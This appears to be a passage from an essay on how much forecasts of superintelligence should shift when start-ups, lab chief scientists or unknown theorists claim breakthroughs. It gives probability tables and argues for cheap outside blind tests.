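**A funded start-up** has to impress investors and recruits before it has much to sell, so it has a reason to make bold claims. It also has an honest reason to keep its method secret, because larger companies could copy it. Judging by Subquadratic and TypeSafe, "we have something useful" might have an even chance of being true, and "this leads to superintelligence" perhaps a 1 in 200 chance. The test should compare the start-up's system with the best public model on tasks that an outside evaluator chooses. If the company pays the evaluator, it should agree beforehand that every result can be published.

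**A laboratory's chief scientist** knows what the laboratory has and would lose some standing by misleading people. But excitement helps with recruitment and fundraising, and contracts usually limit the details a scientist can give. OpenAI's record is mixed, since the talk about Q* had some basis but the claim that ten Erdős problems had been "solved" did not. Suppose that, before any hint, the chance that the laboratory has a large unpublished advance is 20%. If its chief scientist would hint at a real advance 60% of the time, and would give a similar hint 35% of the time without one, a hint raises the chance to 30%. It would help to ask for an outside evaluator, such as METR, to test the unreleased model, or for a dated prediction of a specific measurement.

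| Claimant | Chance that the claim is true | Rise in the forecast if it is | Change after the bare claim | Change after also passing the 1-in-1,000 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown theorist | 1 in 4,000 | 40 points | 0.01 points | 8 points |
| Funded start-up | 1 in 200 | 40 points | 0.2 points | 33 points |
| Chief scientist | 30%, up from 20% | 10 points | 1 point | 8 points |

The chief scientist's hint counts for 100 times as much as the theorist's claim, but it still moves the forecast by only one point. A forecast of 50% already includes the expectation that leading laboratories will keep making advances, so news of one is less surprising. For the same reason, 0.2 points is too large a change for a start-up's claim if the forecast already includes the chance that some start-up will succeed.

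The last column assumes that the test covers the entire claim, and such a test is hard to arrange. Appen's tests of SubQ made it much more likely that Subquadratic had a fast form of attention, but hardly changed the chance that it had a route to superintelligence.

### Checking claims that are probably false

Checking a claim can be sensible even without believing it. Suppose a blind test costs $100 to run. Testing all 200 false claimants a year would cost $20,000, so over 20 years the testers would spend $400,000 and find one real method. That would be cheap for a discovery that could change the world, especially if they would otherwise learn of it from whoever used it first. The testers would also need a stricter second test to follow up about four false passes.

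The NSA's advice on encryption follows similar reasoning. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Organisations that change their encryption now protect themselves against that and against future quantum computers, so they can act without knowing how serious the secret weaknesses found by Anthropic and OpenAI are.

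The more expensive a precaution is, the better the evidence for it should be. Anyone can make the stakes sound higher by promising more, so if the response depended only on the stakes, whoever made the most extravagant claim would get the most. Verses AI asked OpenAI, on the strength of an open letter, to stop competing and help it instead, which would have cost billions of dollars. OpenAI could reasonably have offered to spend a day testing the claim.
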